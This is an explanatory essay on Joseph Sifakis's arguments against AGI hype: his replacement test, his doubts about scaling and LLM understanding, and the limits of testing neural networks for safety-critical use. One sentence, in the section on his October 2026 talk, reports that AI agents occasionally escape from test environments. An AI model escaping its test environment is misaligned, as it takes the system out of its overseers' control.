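# Joseph Sifakis on AGI hype and the limits of large language models

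## Who is Joseph Sifakis, and why does he say AGI is not near?

Joseph Sifakis is a Greek-born computer scientist who works in France and China. In 2007 he shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson for model checking, a way of proving by computer that hardware or software will behave as its designers intended. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, he has written and lectured against the idea that machines are about to match human intelligence. He accepts that current AI is useful and often impressive, but argues that the companies building it have mistaken one component of an intelligent machine for the whole, and that their plan for improving it, which is mostly to build larger versions of the same systems, has no technical basis.

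A neural network consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives good outputs on examples. A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a very big neural network that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict and produce language. Symbolic AI is the older tradition, in which programmers write down facts and rules and the machine draws conclusions from them by logic. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across the whole range of human tasks. Sifakis adds that it must also coordinate those tasks.

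### From model checking to autonomous systems

Sifakis grew up in Heraklion, on Crete, and trained as an electrical engineer in Athens. In 1970 he left Greece, then under a military dictatorship he opposed, and went to Grenoble on a three-month passport to study theoretical physics. In *A.M. Turing Award Oral History Interview with Joseph Sifakis* (Calude, 2019), he said that he saw his first computer in Grenoble, switched to informatics the same year, and lived in France for four years without papers.

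Sifakis soon entered the field of program verification. At the time, people proved by hand that a program did what it should, and success depended on how clever they were. Sifakis wanted a machine to do the job. This limited him to systems with a finite number of states, because a computer can build a complete model of such a system and check a property against all of it.

For example, a crossing might have two traffic lights, each red or green, which gives four combinations. The property to prove is that both are never green together. The computer starts with both lights red. It adds every state the controller can reach in one step (one light green, the other red), then every state reachable from those, and continues until it finds no new states. If "both green" is not among the states found, it cannot happen, however long the lights run, whereas watching them for a year would show only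 that it had not happened yet.

Even a system of fifteen on/off components has 32,768 joint states, and Sifakis's first tool could handle only about 20,000. A member of his thesis jury objected that there is no such thing as a finite-state program, but communication protocols turned out to be close enough to finite-state. The companies that became Airbus and Schneider Electric then took an interest because they wanted guarantees for critical software. In 1993 Sifakis founded the Verimag laboratory in Grenoble, which worked with them.

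This background explains much of his attitude to AI. In *Testing System Intelligence*, Sifakis (2023) says that reasoning on a model of a system can prove statements about its every state or every run, while testing can only refute them. Nobody can yet extract a usable model of that kind from a large neural network, so an engineer of his school cannot prove such statements about one.

By the mid-1990s, though, Sifakis had decided that verification alone was "somehow hopeless" for complex systems, and he left the field to study design, starting with the computers inside aircraft, satellites and consumer devices. When Calude asked him in 2019 for the next big challenge, he named autonomy. A thermostat is automated, with the single goal of keeping the temperature between two bounds. A self-driving car would be autonomous, because it would have to reach another city while avoiding the cyclist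 in front of it, on a road full of people pursuing their own goals. Sifakis now directs an institute for trustworthy autonomous systems at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen.

### What he has kept saying, and what he has changed

Sifakis was already sceptical in the 2019 interview, three years before ChatGPT was released. He called the singularity, the supposed moment when computers overtake human intelligence, a "completely crazy idea", and thought AI was going through the usual cycle of inflated hopes and disappointment.

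That did not change his view. In *AI*, the slides for a talk in Vienna that July, Sifakis (2023) complained of a "frenzy of optimism" fed by the media and large technology companies. He said that AI supplied the elements of intelligent systems but no principles for putting them together the way engineers put together bridges. He repeated the point in May 2025 in Science and Technology Daily's *Right Way to AI* (2025), where he described AI as still in its "infancy" and AGI as more of a buzzword from technology companies. Cremin (2025), in *Turing Award winner Joseph Sifakis discusses bringing AI into autonomous systems*, reported that he told students in Shenzhen that October that autonomous systems near the human level would take sustained, long-term effort. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026), a September paper, opens by again describing AI as in its infancy.

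Sifakis's diagnosis has hardly changed in three years, though AI systems have changed a great deal. In 2023 he objected that each AI system handled a single task in a single domain, which is not true of the models of 2026. He now directs his criticism at AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step jobs on a user's behalf. His remedy has also become more specific. The 2023 paper mostly called for new foundations, while the 2026 paper gives a blueprint for an agent built around an explicit store of knowledge, with separate modules for perceiving, reacting to the world and looking after the agent's own condition.

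Sifakis made his largest concession in a talk on 20 October 2026. *图灵奖得主斯发基斯：AI自我演化叙事的背后，是公司利益与责任规避* (蒋, 2026) reports that he acknowledged agents are advancing quickly, beat people at some tasks, show signs of improving themselves and occasionally escape from test environments. He said full autonomy was still far off because these systems work in controlled settings. He also said agents are strong at destructive tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities, and weak at constructive ones. That claim is hard to reconcile with the proofs of famous open problems that AI systems constructed in the same year.

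### The replacement test

Sifakis's claim that AGI is not near would mean little without a way to measure how far away it is. In Vienna, he explained that he considers one agent as intelligent as another at a task if it can successfully take the other's place. By this measure, a machine is as intelligent as a human driver if it can replace the driver, and a person is as intelligent as a janitor robot if the person can clean to the robot's standard.

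The formal version in *Testing System Intelligence* has three ingredients. The context C is the setting in which both systems work; for driving, it covers the roads, the signals, the weather and the traffic rules. The success criterion P says, for each input and the output that follows, whether the system did the job. The inputs t are the individual cases, such as a driving scenario with a starting position, a speed and a destination. System S₁ can then replace system S₂ if, for every input t,

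$$P(t,\ C[S_2]\,(t)) \Rightarrow P(t,\ C[S_1]\,(t))$$

The new system must succeed wherever the old one does. Success can include speed, in which case a machine that gives the right answer too late fails.

Suppose a human driver and a machine face the same 100 scenarios. The human handles 95 and the machine 99, but the human handles the one that the machine fails.

| Number of scenarios | Human | Machine |
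|---|---|---|
| 94 | handles | handles |
| 5 | fails | handles |
| 1 | handles | fails |

The machine fails the test because one scenario makes the left side of the implication true and the right side false, and the implication must hold for every input. The human cannot replace the machine either, because of the five cases in the second row. The two are therefore not comparable, even though one makes five times as many mistakes as the other.

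This strictness has some merit. Engineers who replace a part expect the new one to do everything the old one did, and road users rely on what they know drivers can manage. Sifakis told 吴 (2026), in *图灵奖得主希发基思：警惕AI“要挟式”示强，AI闯祸必须对开发者追责*, that self-driving systems often do well in situations that people find hard and badly in some that people find simple, and that this mismatch confuses and annoys other road users. The one bad scenario in the table is an example of this mismatch.

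However, it gives perverse results as a rule for deciding what to put on the road. A machine that succeeded in the same 95 cases as the human and failed in the same five would pass. If each failure is a crash, a regulator who applied the rule literally would approve the machine that crashes five times and reject the one that crashes once. Human drivers would also fail when compared with each other, since one brakes late in fog and another misjudges gaps when merging, and a tired driver would fail when compared with himself rested.

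The result depends on what counts as a single case. Suppose t is a year of driving by a whole fleet in one city, and P requires that serious injuries stay below some number. The formula is unchanged, but the 99-out-of-100 machine now has a good chance of passing, because the yearly total can stay below the limit despite its rare failures. Sifakis himself moves towards statistics later in the paper, because physical tasks have infinitely many possible cases and in practice one can only estimate how likely two systems are to be equivalent. The test works better as a way to make people specify the task, the setting and the standard than as a pass mark. Sifakis uses it this way when he writes that calling one system smarter than another is meaningless until someone has specified the task and the criteria for success.

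For AGI, Sifakis would apply the test to a characteristic set of tasks that need human skills. Because a system would have to meet this strict condition on every task and also coordinate between tasks, AGI is a long way off almost by definition.

### Why driving and not conversation

The best-known test of machine intelligence is the one Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a questioner exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Sifakis treats it as a replacement test where the task is conversation, and he thinks conversation is a poor choice. Success depends on a judge's opinion, and nobody can write down P for a good answer the way they can write down "no collision".

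He also makes a more theoretical objection. Conversations of limited length are finite in number, so a machine could in principle pass by looking up every reply in an enormous table. He argues that this wouldn't work for physical tasks, because they involve continuous quantities. This argument is weaker than it looks. There are about 10 to the power 1,431 possible messages of 1,000 characters, even using only 26 letters and a space, which is far too many for any real machine to store. And a car's computer receives digitised sensor readings, so any drive that ends can produce only finitely many sequences of readings.

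His better reason is that conversation covers little of what people do. In his account, an autonomous agent has to perceive its surroundings, build a model of them, balance goals that may conflict, plan, and use stored knowledge to fill gaps in what it perceives. It also has to work with other agents. A fleet of cars can jam a city even if each car drives safely and takes a sensible route. Sifakis calls the missing ability collective intelligence, and it is why he regards autonomous systems, rather than better chatbots, as the "ultimate stage" of AI.

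That is only one possible standard for AGI. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. He notes that this leaves out the physical world and most actual jobs, and concludes that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, reported at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 that one of OpenAI's leaders had said AGI was already here. Sifakis could accept every benchmark score behind these claims and still reject the claims, because the scores come from the part of human work that he thinks matters least for deciding whether an AI is AGI. The dispute is partly about what "AGI" means. But an AI that did most desk work and most science would change the world a great deal even if it never merged onto a motorway, and Sifakis's standard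 is a poor way to detect that change.

### The case against scaling

The disagreement over scaling is about facts. Scaling means improving AI with more data, more computing power and larger models. Sifakis describes its central idea as the hope that common sense and reasoning will emerge once a model is big enough, and calls this a "technically unfounded gamble". He argues that machine learning suits perception but is bad at the precise step-by-step prediction needed to plan in a world that reacts. He would combine neural networks with symbolic AI inside ordinary systems engineering.

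He also thinks the gamble on scaling suits those who make it, because it justifies investments of many billions and opens a "compute divide" that only the richest companies can cross. In *AI*, an article for a Chinese science forum's journal, Sifakis (2026) goes further and describes a blitzkrieg meant to eliminate companies, or even countries, that can't spend as much.

Sifakis gives little evidence for these claims. His reference for the "gamble" is a personal communication, and he offers no experiment showing that larger models stop improving at reasoning or planning. The point about motive proves little, since a plan can enrich the people behind it and also work. It could also be raised against him, because his own institute does the research he says the field neglects, and the same article presents China as very well placed to lead that research.

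Others shared his view. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, reported a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which more than three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. These opinions date from early 2025, before most of the results that now bear on the question.

Sifakis's main historical example is the self-driving car. Companies promised full autonomy by 2020 and did not deliver it. He is referring to Elon Musk's 2019 prediction of Tesla robotaxis within a year. The failure is a fair warning about forecasts from people with something to sell, but it is weaker evidence about what is possible. Robotaxis now operate in American cities, as Sifakis acknowledges when he discusses their troubles there. He made a more careful point to 吴 in October 2026, that running in a limited area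 is a different problem from running anywhere, in any conditions. In the terms of his own test, C has grown from nothing to parts of some cities, but it is still far from "any road".

His other evidence is the weakness of AI agents. They can book a restaurant table or summarise a document, he writes, but they fail in the unpredictable physical world. He cites Gartner's prediction that companies will cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027, and its estimate that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors claiming to sell agents really do. He also cites Forrester's finding that roughly three-quarters of enterprises are adopting agents but only a tiny minority run them in production. Both firms are consultancies that sell advice on these decisions, and the 40% figure is a forecast. Slow adoption can also reflect cost or poor management as much as the limits of the technology.

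Language models translate plain questions into database queries with under 90% accuracy, and he calculates that even at 90%, a run of ten queries would be entirely right only 35% of the time. This assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never notices and repairs one. Recent agents do better than his calculation suggests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Tasks that long take far more than ten steps, so an agent that got each step right 90% of the time and never recovered from an error would fail almost all of them.

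More recent results also weigh against his claim that agents can plan only in static environments. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. The game has fixed rules, unlike real life, but its opponents do act against the player.

### How machines did as replacements in 2026

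Epoch AI, the research group behind that newsletter, ran the closest thing to a replacement test in 2026. Its staff tested models on 11 realistic tasks from their own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that they held the models to the standards they expect of people and required them to gather context and use tools as an employee would. In October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the grading rubric.

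*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported the next round in November. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score almost the same on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

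These results are strong evidence for Sifakis's view that a high benchmark score is different from the ability to replace a worker, even in desk jobs that don't involve the physical world. But there are two reasons not to read too much into them. Epoch compared the models with a standard, whereas Sifakis's test compares them case by case with an actual employee, who would presumably also miss the standard sometimes. And if the rubrics of the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model gained 17 points in about a month.

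Sifakis expects AI to look weakest in the physical world, where results so far are mixed. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reported giving general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid robot and setting it ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That is far from replacing anyone, though these models grew out of systems for producing text. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. We would need to know the human packers' success rate on the same parts before calling the robot a replacement. A production line, with its few goals and predictable surroundings, is also the sort of controlled setting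 that Sifakis excludes when he speaks of autonomy. Still, the robot was handling real objects in a working factory, so "they fail in the physical world" is too blunt.

Forecasters disagree by decades. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", moved its estimates earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). Its forecasters there all expect AI able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development, and they put the chance that AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 between 35% and 65%. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), asked its panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person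 with a strong record of past predictions, said 2047. The panel answered in April and May, before the autumn's models and mathematical results, so its estimates may already be outdated.

Sifakis names no year in either paper, so his "long way to go" is hard to compare with these forecasts. The panel's dates would fit his view well enough, since its milestone leaves out the physical jobs he considers hardest. The AI Futures Project's forecast would conflict with his view. If AI replaces the best AI researchers in 2027, it will have passed a replacement test in one of the most demanding occupations, and it will have replaced the people who would otherwise have to solve the problems of autonomy on his list.

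## Why does he say that language models do not understand?

Sifakis doubts that machines can take over people's work partly because he thinks they do not understand what they are doing. In *Testing System Intelligence*, he says that people understand the world through a mental model of it, a vast network of concepts, rules and patterns that they build up over a lifetime by learning and reasoning. He calls this common sense, and people use it to interpret what they see, read and hear.

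### Common sense

Understanding works in two directions, according to Sifakis. Signals from the senses call up something in a person's mental model, and that model in turn shapes what the person perceives. His example is a stop sign partly covered in snow. A driver's concept of a stop sign includes its size, colour and upright position, so the driver can recognise the sign from a patch of red of the right size in the right place and mentally fill in the part under the snow. He argues that a neural network has no such concept, only patterns drawn from its training images, so it has to be trained on stop signs in every kind of weather.

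The Vienna slides also include a sequence of images that people recognise almost at once as an air accident. Sifakis says a machine may be able to name the objects in each frame but lacks the knowledge to infer what happened. He still held this view in December 2025, when he told Li, Cheng and Zheng that AI cannot truly compete with people without common sense (*Turing Award winner*, 2025).

He reports no experiment on either example. The claim about the stop sign is too strong, because networks are trained to handle images they have never seen, and they can do so to varying degrees. Both examples also suit the image classifiers of a few years ago, which learned only to label pictures. Many current models learn from text and images together, and the text contains a great deal about snow, road signs and plane crashes. These models can describe what is happening in a scene as well as list the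 objects in it. Whether they do so using anything like a person's model of the world is a harder question.

### Fast and slow thinking

Sifakis borrows a distinction between two modes of thought from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Fast thinking is automatic and effortless, and we use it to walk, speak and play the piano. Slow thinking is conscious and deliberate, and produces mathematics and science.

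In his slides, Sifakis compares neural networks to fast thinking and conventional programs to slow thinking. Neural networks learn from examples, as children do, to tell cats from dogs, without following any procedure that someone could write down. Conventional programs follow explicit steps that engineers can understand and verify. People combine both kinds of thinking. Sifakis says that machines are better than people at learning from data with very many variables, but fail to connect what they learn to symbolic knowledge, meaning concepts, statements and rules.

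The comparison suited the chatbots of 2023, which answered immediately, better than it suits current models, which often work through many intermediate steps first. In his September 2026 paper, Sifakis discusses chain of thought and tree of thoughts, and grants that tree of thoughts can explore several lines of reasoning and backtrack. He objects that this search takes place within a fixed problem, without new information from a changing world. That may be a real limit on planning, but it differs from his 2023 complaint. A mathematician at a desk also searches within a fixed problem, and Kahneman would call that slow thinking.

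### Why test scores do not persuade him

An LLM produces text one small piece at a time. It uses the text so far to give every possible next piece a probability, then picks one. Training rewards it for predicting what people wrote, whether or not that is true. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, relays the example that the phrase "pigs fly" may well be more common than "pigs walk". Sifakis concludes that the training data do not account for meaning.

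Language models do well on tests of language understanding, but Sifakis argues that the tests are not rigorous enough to support the conclusions companies draw from them. One reason is that they depend on a judge's opinion, as the Turing test does. Sifakis points out that no formal rule leads from "What is the capital of France?" to "Paris". Everyone will agree that Paris is correct, but people won't agree about whether an answer is fair or unbiased.

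Tests of language also lack a coverage criterion, a measure of how much of a system's possible behaviour a set of tests has exercised. Someone testing an ordinary program can count the share of its lines that the tests have run. In a vaccine trial, statisticians choose the sample so that each group appears in proportion to its importance. Nobody knows what the corresponding groups would be for English, so nobody can show that a few thousand questions represent all the others. In a table of the evidence that tests can give, Sifakis lists "conclusive evidence" for a flight controller, "statistical evidence" for a vaccine and "no objective evidence" for ChatGPT. By 2026 he was dismissing claims of superintelligence based on benchmark scores as superficial and as marketing.

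Sifakis is right that benchmarks have limited coverage, but so do exams for people. No exam covers all of English or medicine, and we still learn something from who passes. Sifakis anticipates this objection and says that exams work for people because human thinking is robust and common sense keeps people from contradicting themselves, whereas slight changes to a question change a neural network's answer. His case against benchmarks therefore depends on a factual claim about how stable the models' answers are. He also makes an exception for parts of language with an exact meaning. These include computer code and formal proofs, and a machine can check a formal proof without interpreting anything.

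### The Chinese room

His other argument is philosophical, and it would apply even to a model that answered every question perfectly. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, which he cannot read. He uses the rulebook to choose which Chinese characters to pass back, based only on the shapes of the ones he received. If the rules are good enough, the people outside will think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker, though Searle does not understand a word. Searle argued that a computer running a program does the same thing he does in the room, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

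Sifakis takes a slightly different lesson from this, that nobody can detect understanding by experiment. In his 2026 paper he repeats the point and adds that tests of behaviour cannot distinguish a simulation of thinking from real thinking. But if a model's answers cannot reveal whether it understands, he can't use its mistakes to show that it doesn't, so he has to argue from how the model works.

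The best-known reply to Searle is that he is only one part of the system, and that the whole system (man, rulebook and notes) understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do the work in his head and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say this assumes his conclusion, because the memorised rules might support an understanding of Chinese that the English speaker has no access to.

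Others say the room lacks contact with the world. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), the philosopher Cheryl Chen argues that someone who says "It's raining" has felt rain on their skin, and that real understanding requires being embedded in the world in a way ChatGPT is not. Her argument is close to Sifakis's view of common sense. It also implies that a machine with the right senses and experience might understand, which Searle denied.

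Rapaport argues that if a language model "at bottom" only strings words together by probability, then a human brain at bottom only fires neurons. Almost everyone accepts that firing neurons can produce meaning, so a low-level description of a system's parts is not enough to show what the whole system can do.

The most direct challenge to Sifakis is the view that enough structure among symbols can amount to meaning. Most of what "Tuesday" means is its place in the seven-day cycle and its links to weeks, dates and appointments, all of which someone could learn from text. But a person who knew every sentence about red and had never seen it would seem to be missing something. Critics compare a language model to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each definition leads only to more characters. That objection seems good for "red" but poor for "Tuesday"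 or "prime number", so whether structure is enough for meaning may depend on the part of language.

I find none of these replies decisive, and neither does the field.

In the Harvard Gazette article, the AI researcher Keyon Vafa says there is "definitely no consensus" even on what it would mean for something to understand. Harnad, in *Language writ large*, agrees with Sifakis that ChatGPT does not understand, but adds that nobody understands how it can do what it does. That weakens any argument that relies on how the models work. "It only predicts the next word" describes the task a network learned, but we can infer little from it about what the network had to develop internally to do that task well.

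### Skill and trust

The Chinese room is also hard to reconcile with Sifakis's own replacement test, which depends only on a machine's results. Suppose the room replaced a human letter-writer and met every criterion for the job. Under the replacement test, it would be at least as intelligent as the letter-writer at that task, even though it would understand nothing according to Searle's argument. Yet in the same paper Sifakis quotes a dictionary definition that makes understanding part of intelligence.

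The best defence is that he needs the two ideas for different purposes. Sifakis writes in 2026 that passing a benchmark shows that an agent has certain skills under specific, controlled conditions, not that it is trustworthy. Results are enough to establish skill, but trust concerns cases that nobody tested, where it helps to know what the agent knows and why it decides as it does. A letter-writer who understands a letter about medicine will question a dose that makes no sense, whereas a system that has only done well on past letters might copy it out.

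This defence is reasonable, but it doesn't need Searle's argument. The worry about the dose is that good results in tested cases may not carry over to others, and better tests can reduce that worry. They can't answer Searle's objection, because his room already gives the right answer every time. If his argument works against language models, it also works against the remedy Sifakis proposes, an agent with an explicit store of facts, rules and goals that engineers can inspect. The man in the room has a rulebook that anyone can inspect, and Searle says he still understands nothing.

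### Do small changes still change the answer?

Researchers can test his claim about steadiness. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 544 questions that people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

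The Google team started with questions that each tested one basic ability. They kept a question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. It also had to be simple, easy to relate to and surprising for a leading model to fail. The team then added three variants of each question, which change the wording, the objects or the layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

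The researchers tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on repeated tries and on every variant in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal identifies the top scorer as GPT-6.2 Astra. For the weakest of the 18, the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it consistently was 80 percentage points.

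Sifakis was right that models can answer a question correctly and then fail a close variant of it. But the drop from about 97% to 86% overstates the effect of changing the question. A model that got a random 3% of its answers wrong would get four in a row right only 89% of the time, even if the wording made no difference. The team also chose questions that a model had already got wrong, so they are not a fair sample of easy questions. Kelly and colleagues describe them as tasks that a majority of people can complete, so some people may fail them too.

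Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with it than with text. This fits the idea that models grasp "Tuesday" better than "red". Sifakis would expect models to have the most trouble with common sense, but only four of the exam's 136 families test common-sense and physical reasoning, and two test cause and effect. These numbers may be small because it is hard to find simple questions of this kind that a leading model still gets wrong, but they could also reflect what the team chose to write.

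### Reasoning and creativity

In Vienna, Sifakis said that machines could not surpass people in creative thinking and had only a limited ability to create and apply symbolic knowledge. He conceded in the accompanying paper that language models might lead to efficient solutions to some symbolic reasoning problems. In September 2026, he still wrote that AI systems based on machine learning have "very limited reasoning capabilities".

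*AlienBench* (2026) is a small test of creativity in which models invent alien creatures and are scored on how far the results depart from familiar ones. Crowdsourced participants' creatures scored lower than the worst model's. But the participants were not professional writers, the judges were language models, and a strange creature is not necessarily a good idea. Scores also shifted when the researchers reworded the prompt, which gives some further support to Sifakis's point about steadiness.

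Mathematics provides much stronger evidence. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic's model Claude had helped to find the proof, which ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

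Three days after Alpöge's release, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The problem had been open since the late 1970s and concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The number of terms grows very quickly with the size of the table, but the determinant has a shortcut that avoids working through them all. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, and that the number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

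These results refute the general statement that AI's reasoning is very limited. They also refute the claim that machines cannot create symbolic knowledge or surpass people in creative thinking, since mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years. Nautilus' *Does GPT-4 Really Understand What We're Saying?* distinguishes sharing a meaning with someone from "constructive" understanding, the ability to learn some mathematics and then apply it to a new problem. The article's verdict on GPT-4 was "probably not". By the constructive standard, the models of November 2026 understand a good deal of mathematics.

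Sifakis could reply that Lean is a symbolic system, so a neural network working with Lean is the kind of hybrid he recommends. He could add that a person helped. Alpöge, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Both points are fair, and the combination's success supports Sifakis's programme. But a proof checker like Lean mainly accepts or rejects the steps someone gives it. Finding the right steps takes reasoning, and Claude did much of it.

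The proofs do not affect the Chinese room argument, because anyone who thinks behaviour cannot reveal understanding will think the same of a proof. They also provide little evidence about common sense in the physical world, since mathematics has exact rules and does not require sight. They do strengthen one of Sifakis's better points, that a rational agent should pass an easier test if it can pass a harder one of the same kind. People break this rule too, but seldom as badly as AI, which can help prove the Riemann hypothesis and still miscount coffee mugs.

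## Why does he say they cannot be trusted in critical roles?

When an AI does well at hard tasks but fails at easy ones, nobody can predict where it will go wrong. Sifakis starts from this problem when he objects to using such systems in cars, hospitals and power grids. He argues that engineers have no way to show that a neural network is safe enough for work in which a failure can kill. He thinks that with a language model, they cannot even write down what they would need to show.

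### Why engineers can only test a neural network

Model checking needs a model that describes everything a system can do. The owner of a neural network can read every weight and follow every calculation, but has no description of the whole network simple enough to reason about. In 2023 Sifakis said that such a description is possible in theory for feed-forward networks, in which signals pass through the layers in one direction, but that these networks are too complex for it to be feasible in practice.

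Researchers have proved properties of small neural networks. Many networks use units that pass on the sum of their inputs if it is positive and output zero otherwise. For any fixed pattern of "on" and "off" units, the network reduces to a linear formula, and a program can check a property of that formula exactly. Checking every pattern is difficult because there can be 1,024 of them for ten units and about 10 to the power 90 for 300. Reluplex, a 2017 tool that Sifakis cites, rules out patterns in large groups. Its makers used it to prove properties of collision-avoidance networks for drones, which had 300 such units. A large language model has millions of units, so this reply to Sifakis applies to some components of a critical system but not yet to the models that prompted his warnings.

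That leaves testing. Testers can't try every possible input, so they usually sort inputs into groups that ought to give the same result, then try one from each group. This method is less reliable for neural networks. An image classifier may change its answer when a photograph is altered too slightly for people to notice, so a correct answer on one picture doesn't show that the classifier will get the rest of the group right. Sifakis thinks better statistics might deal with this for image classifiers and self-driving cars. His table of the evidence that tests can give lists "statistical evidence" with a question mark for both, because nobody has worked out how to choose a representative sample of pictures or traffic.

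In his September 2026 paper, Sifakis also separates technical systems from non-technical ones. A system is technical if a mathematical condition determines whether its output is correct for a given input. He counts chess programs and autopilots as technical, since anyone can compute from positions and speeds whether two cars collided. An LLM is non-technical because it answers in language, which a person has to interpret before judging the answer.

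The distinction is useful, but it fits tasks better than systems. The same LLM does a technical task when it writes a proof for a computer to check and a non-technical one when it comforts a patient. A self-driving car also relies on cameras, and deciding whether a blurred shape is a cyclist requires interpretation, although whether the car hits someone is a matter of fact.

### One failure in a hundred million hours

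For safety-critical tasks, Sifakis wants failure rates of around 10⁻⁸ per hour of operation, or one failure in 100 million hours. He says AI components cannot currently reach this level. Even if they did, testing alone could hardly confirm it.

Suppose a system fails at random at a constant rate λ. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is

$$e^{-\lambda T}$$

To be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than λ per hour, testers need a failure-free run of about 3/λ hours, because a system with that rate would have only a 5% chance of running that long without failing. For λ = 10⁻⁸, that is about 3 × 10⁸ hours, or 3.4 years for a fleet of 10,000 cars running day and night. One failure would raise the requirement to about 5.4 years. A major software update could also make the earlier hours poor evidence about the new version.

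This problem is not peculiar to AI. Sifakis relies on an argument from a 1993 paper by Ricky Butler and George Finelli about ordinary life-critical software. Engineers get around the problem for ordinary software by reasoning about a model of the software as well as testing it, but they can't reason about a large neural network in this way.

Human drivers don't meet his standard either. In the United States, they have a little over one fatal crash for every 100 million miles driven. At an average of 30 miles an hour, those miles take 3.3 million hours, which gives a rate of about 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. If "failure" means a fatal crash, Sifakis is asking for a machine about 35 times safer than human drivers, and the factor is larger if lesser crashes also count.

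Showing that a fleet is no worse than people is much easier. The same 10,000 cars would need about 36 days without a fatal crash. (A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would expect three fatal crashes in that time, so only a considerably safer one is likely to pass.)

A reason to ask more of machines than of people, though, is that every car in a fleet may run the same software. A fault that appears only in freezing fog could affect hundreds of cars on the same morning, whereas one driver's lapse does not cause other drivers to make the same mistake.

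### What the autopilot tests found

Sifakis has better evidence on driving than on language models, because he has helped to test autopilots. In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) tested four open-source autopilots in simulated traffic: Apollo, Autoware and the ones that come with the Carla and LGSVL simulators.

Most of the tests involved three vehicles. The autopilot's car had to join or cross a road while another vehicle approached and a third stood in its way further on. The team worked out from each car's braking and acceleration whether it could get through safely. For a merge, going ahead is safe if

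$$T \le \frac{x_a}{v_l} \quad\text{and}\quad B(v_m) \le x_f$$

T is the time the car needs to reach the merge, xₐ is the approaching vehicle's distance from the merge, and vₗ is the speed limit. B(vₘ) is the car's stopping distance from its speed at the merge, and x_f is the distance from the merge to the vehicle ahead. Starting from rest ten metres before the merge, Apollo needs 3.7 seconds to reach it. A vehicle doing 80 km/h covers 82 metres in that time, so Apollo should wait if the vehicle is any closer. The team used only cases in which a safe course existed, so any failure was the autopilot's fault.

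| Situation | Test cases | Cases with a defect |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | 4,687 | 16.66% |
| Changing lanes | 5,967 | 21.48% |
| Crossing at a yield sign | 3,622 | 50.22% |
| Crossing at traffic lights | 230 | 34.78% |
| All | 14,506 | 27.31% |

The team deliberately concentrated on the point at which a car should switch from waiting to going, so these figures are not crash rates for ordinary driving. Many of the defects were not crashes. At yield signs, only 221 of the 1,819 defects were collisions, and most of the rest were breaches of a rule that two vehicles must not be in the crossing at once. Autoware had no lane-change defects because it never changed lanes.

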